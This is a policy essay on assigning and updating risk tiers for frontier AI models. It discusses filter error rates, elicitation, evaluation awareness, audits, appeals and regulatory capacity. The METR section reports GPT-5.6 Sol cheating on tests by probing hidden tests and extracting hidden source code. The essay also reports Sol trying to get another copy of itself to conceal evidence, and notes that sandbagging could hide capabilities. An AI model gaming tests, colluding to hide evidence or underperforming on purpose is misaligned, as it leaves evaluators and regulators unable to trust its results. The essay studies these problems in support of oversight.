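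OpenAI's announcements give no rate for these mistakes. Even an accurate filter can block far more defenders than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose one cyber request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and 4,995 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one. If vetting lets a provider use a lighter filter for known defenders, most of those wrongful blocks disappear.

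Regulators could require providers to measure how often their safeguards block legitimate security work. A provider could collect real requests from approved security teams, run them through the public version of the system and publish the share it blocked. Without this figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard mainly stops attackers or mainly sends defenders to a less careful competitor.

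### Repairs through Project Glasswing

Restricting the release of a dangerous model can keep it from attackers while defenders use the delay to repair their software. That was the purpose of Project Glasswing, whose members used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in the world's most important software. Ball took the participation of JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft as a sign that serious companies believed in the model's potential. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting of bank leaders about the model.

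Their reaction shows that they took the danger seriously, but not how many flaws the project fixed. The number of flaws found would be a poor substitute, because a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maintainers have written a patch and users have installed it. The most useful measure would be the share of serious flaws that most users had patched before a comparable model became freely available.

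Defenders have less time to prepare as open-weight models catch up. According to AISI, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks through most of 2025, but the gap then narrowed to 4 to 7 months. The NCSC expects open models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. It advises organisations to install patches within hours rather than days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch.

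Large companies can act on that advice more easily than small water utilities can. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for defenders with limited resources, with priority at first for American organisations such as utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It wants them to use the money within six months. The subsidy pays for access to the models, but many of these organisations will also need people who can check the proposed repairs and install them without interrupting essential services.

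## Can a tier be assigned accurately and kept up to date?

OpenAI took more than three weeks to decide that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyber risk, even though it had built the model and could test it freely. A regulator would usually know less about a model than its developer does. Whichever fact sets a system's tier, somebody has to measure it correctly, notice when it changes and decide what to do when the result is unclear.

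### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Evaluators rewrite the instructions, give the model better tools, let it use more computation or train it briefly on similar tasks. Without elicitation, a test may badly underestimate what a determined user could get out of the model.

A low score can therefore have several causes besides a lack of skill. The instructions may be unclear, or the model may lack a tool that real users have. It may stop too early, as Grok sometimes did in RAND's biology study. The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

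Evaluators can show at most that further effort stopped raising a model's score, which doesn't prove that they have found its full ability. A regulator should therefore ask which tools the evaluators provided, how many attempts they allowed and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's software skills by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

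When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its draft submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

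| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Above |

Suppose a law put every model with a horizon of at least 40 hours in the top tier. Sol would have missed the threshold under METR's usual method but met it under either alternative. A cautious regulator might have used the upper end of the confidence interval, but under the usual method that was exactly 40 hours. The threshold would also have been a poor choice because it is longer than any task in the test, so any result near it is an extrapolation. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

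Counting cheating as success treats a model that found the answers as though it had done the work. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. It also gives developers a bad incentive, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score and may stay out of the top tier. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

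METR relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. A regulator could make a similar judgment, but a developer could challenge it more easily than it could challenge a number.

The law could instead specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. The model could enter the higher tier provisionally, as some models already have under companies' own frameworks, while evaluators fixed the tasks and repeated the test by a set deadline. The cheating should also count as evidence in its own right, since an agent that breaks a test's rules may break other rules when it has real permissions. Copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later.

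### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. Sandbagging would make its capability score too low, while better behaviour during tests would make an agent seem safer to trust with credentials than it is.

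There is better evidence that models notice tests than that they change their behaviour as a result. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol and found it reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report that Sol deliberately scored low. AISI suspected that signs of a simulation affected Astra's behaviour in supply-chain tests, but did not establish how much. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

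METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test can't settle whether it had, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

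A short test with no sign of trouble is therefore a weak reason to lower a model's tier. Evaluators could compare the model's behaviour in the test with records of its ordinary use inside the company. They could also train it briefly on a skill it seemed to lack. If its score then jumped, it probably had much of the skill already.

### What should reopen a classification

A correct tier can become wrong when somebody changes the system or the way people use it. Different people are in a position to notice each change:

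| Change | Who could notice | What should reopen the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) | The developer, if the customer uses its training service; otherwise, usually only whoever trains the copy | Training on listed sensitive data, removal of safeguards, or a clear gain on a short test of dangerous skills |
| A new tool or credential | The operator, through its access-management software | Any new power to move money, change live systems or order laboratory work |
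| Several agents working together | Whoever runs the service they communicate through | A shared place to write messages, or the ability to assign one another work |
| A task split between providers | The user, and sometimes a supplier or the victim | An alert from another provider, or an incident that investigators trace to several systems |

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. METR started its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from an earlier finding that incremental improvements on similar models were unlikely to create certain risks. It then judged that the new model had no important changes in its affordances, architecture or training incentives, and measured its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. A regulator could likewise record the assumptions behind each tier assignment, which would lapse when one of them stopped being true. Small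 changes can add up, so the regulator should compare each new version with the last fully tested one.

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to choose "trigger points" for quick tests between full assessments. These can depend on time, training compute or a stage of development, or on changes in user access, affordances or the computing power available during use. The last of these is useful because a developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer, without retraining it or giving it new tools. Companies must justify their choices, and a worrying result can lead to a full assessment.

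A new credential is the easiest change to catch because somebody has to issue it. Access-management software could refuse to give an agent a listed credential until the operator had recorded the agent's new tier. This check would control only the access an agent is granted, so the operator would still need to monitor what the agent did.

Splitting a task between providers is much harder to detect. An attacker might ask one company's model to find a flaw in a program and another's to write code that tests it, then use an open-weight agent to carry out the attack. Either company could reasonably mistake the attacker for a legitimate tester. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related "many-hands problem", in which several companies share responsibility for an agent and none has complete information. They argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it. European regulators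 may have the same difficulty, because the AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office.

A large operation is easier to spot when it runs through one provider. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 targets. The agent carried out 80–90% of the attack autonomously, according to Liu and colleagues. If the group had divided the work among three providers, each company would have held a smaller, less suspicious part of the record.

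Providers could share alerts about suspicious accounts, and a common credential for vetted users would help them recognise the same person across services. But they would also have to share more information about innocent customers, and they would still miss any work done on an open-weight model. The best remaining chance to catch that work may be a check by the target's security team or, in biology, by a DNA supplier.

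Incidents should also prompt a review of a system's tier, but that depends on someone being required to report them. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident can leave out a cyber incident that causes no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. That interpretation carries weight because the Commission alone enforces these rules, but amending the definition would be more reliable.

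Reports also have to arrive quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in August that leading developers report quarterly on how far they have automated AI research, and report material changes within four business days (ARI, 2026). The deadline for material changes would also work for a change that might put a model in a higher tier. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggest regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is reasonable for procedures but far too long for a list of dangerous capabilities. A regulator also needs a quick way to lower a model's tier, since open-weight models can match a restricted model within months.

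### The cost of mistakes

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 deployments, of which 10 are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 9 dangerous deployments and about 50 harmless ones, and misses 1. Only about 15% of the 59 flagged deployments are dangerous.

If the regulator lowers the score at which it flags a deployment, it can catch more dangerous deployments but will also flag more harmless ones. In the table below, each wrongly flagged deployment costs its owner $50,000 in unnecessary controls. The last three columns give the total cost of both kinds of mistake for different amounts of harm from a missed dangerous deployment.

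| Threshold | Dangerous deployments missed | Harmless deployments flagged | Total cost if each miss costs $200,000 | If each miss costs $2 million | If each miss costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 | 10 | **$1.3 million** | $8.5 million | $80.5 million |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1 | 50 | $2.7 million | **$4.5 million** | $22.5 million |
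| Low: catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 0.1 on average | 198 | $9.9 million | $10.1 million | **$11.9 million** |

The high threshold is best if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The low one is best if a miss is more than about 165 times as bad, and the middle one is best in between. An agent that can send embarrassing emails and one that can help with a biological weapon therefore shouldn't face the same threshold, even if the test is equally accurate for both.

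Less burdensome controls would also justify a lower threshold. The regulator could isolate flagged systems for a few weeks and reserve the permanent controls for those that failed a more thorough test. If this second test had the same error rates as the middle threshold and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 11 of the 59 deployments would remain flagged, and about three-quarters of those would be dangerous. But the regulator would miss about two dangerous deployments instead of one. The errors also might not be independent, because a model that recognised the first test could recognise the second.

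In practice the regulator wouldn't know that its test caught 90% of dangerous deployments. It could try the test on systems that experts knew to be dangerous, but there may be very few of them. If the test caught 9 out of 10 such systems, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The regulator should publish that uncertainty along with the threshold.

### Who assigns the tier?

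The developer knows the most about its model and can classify it fastest, but it also loses the most from a high tier. The EU's Code and the American state laws still let companies define many of their own capability thresholds. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards instead. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory, independent audits.

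An audit can catch a company that ignored its own test results, but it is less useful if the company correctly followed a weak procedure. Under a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, a mistake might also go unnoticed for months. Audits therefore suit ordinary deployments better than a new model that could cause a catastrophe in its first week.

Outside evaluators can test such a model before release, but their independence depends on the terms of their access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says both sides understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It still warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law could give evaluators the right to access the model and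 to publish their conclusions with trade secrets removed.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that goes further. It would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". The government could block a model that independent tests found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Evaluators inside a company could more easily see the internal records that METR considers necessary. But they might grow too close to the company's staff, so someone other than the company should choose and pay them.

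*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the American government define the tiers. Several agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies to check those safeguards as the models were built. The proposal's precedents are the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. But AI capability is harder to measure than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh. METR got three very different results for one model. A common scale would stop companies from choosing the most convenient definition, but it wouldn't make the measurements more accurate.

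Prior approval, in which a company can't release a model until the government agrees, is the only one of these arrangements that can stop a dangerous release in time. It is also the one in which the regulator's mistakes have the greatest effect. During the restrictions of June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval, and predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, criticise the government for improvising with laws written for other purposes, and want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing.

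The United States would need to build most of that expertise. Its testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A regulator in that position could hardly overrule a company that knew its model far better. The Code's chairs have a similar worry about Europe and want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

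American policy may change soon. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a framework in October that includes a federal role in testing. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but they expect that states may act faster.

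### Checking constraints instead of predicting danger

Regulators could depend less on uncertain tests by regulating what companies do. In the Just Security article *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

An auditor can check, for example, whether a model's test environment has an internet connection, whether its credentials expire on time and whether a person approved a payment, but can't directly observe whether the model's risk is "acceptable". Such checks would give the same result even if the model recognised that it was being evaluated.

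Verifiable constraints make a tier easier to enforce because they show that a company applied a control. They don't show that the control was strong enough to contain agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, and the law would still have to say which companies belong in the tier that requires the most expensive controls.

### Appeals and attempts to avoid a tier

A company that disagrees with its tier needs a way to challenge it. The Code's chairs want a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk. They wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but expect the compute threshold to capture models no longer near the frontier. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting before release, would put a time limit on decisions to block a model and make them as reversible as possible.

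An appeal could begin with written reasons and a new test by a different evaluator. For the most serious dangers, the higher tier should stay in force during the appeal, because a wrongly released open-weight model can't be recalled. The regulator would then need a short deadline for deciding the appeal, or a company could lose most of a model's commercial life while it waited.

Companies will appeal only when a tier is too high. Nobody inside the process has a similar reason to challenge a tier that is too low, so employees and outside researchers should also be able to ask for a review. The Code's chairs recommend that the AI Office have a dedicated whistleblower channel, and that channel could receive these requests.

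Companies may also design their systems to stay just outside a tier. Removing an agent's credentials makes it safer, but other methods change only the measurement. A developer could give its model few attempts and weak tools during testing, stop training just below a compute threshold, or release a low-scoring version and then offer a stronger one as an update.

A regulator can make this harder by setting a minimum effort for elicitation and by testing updates against the last fully assessed version. It could also test a random sample of the systems that score just below the threshold. If unusually many companies report scores in that range, the regulator should suspect that they are aiming for it and examine how they ran their tests.
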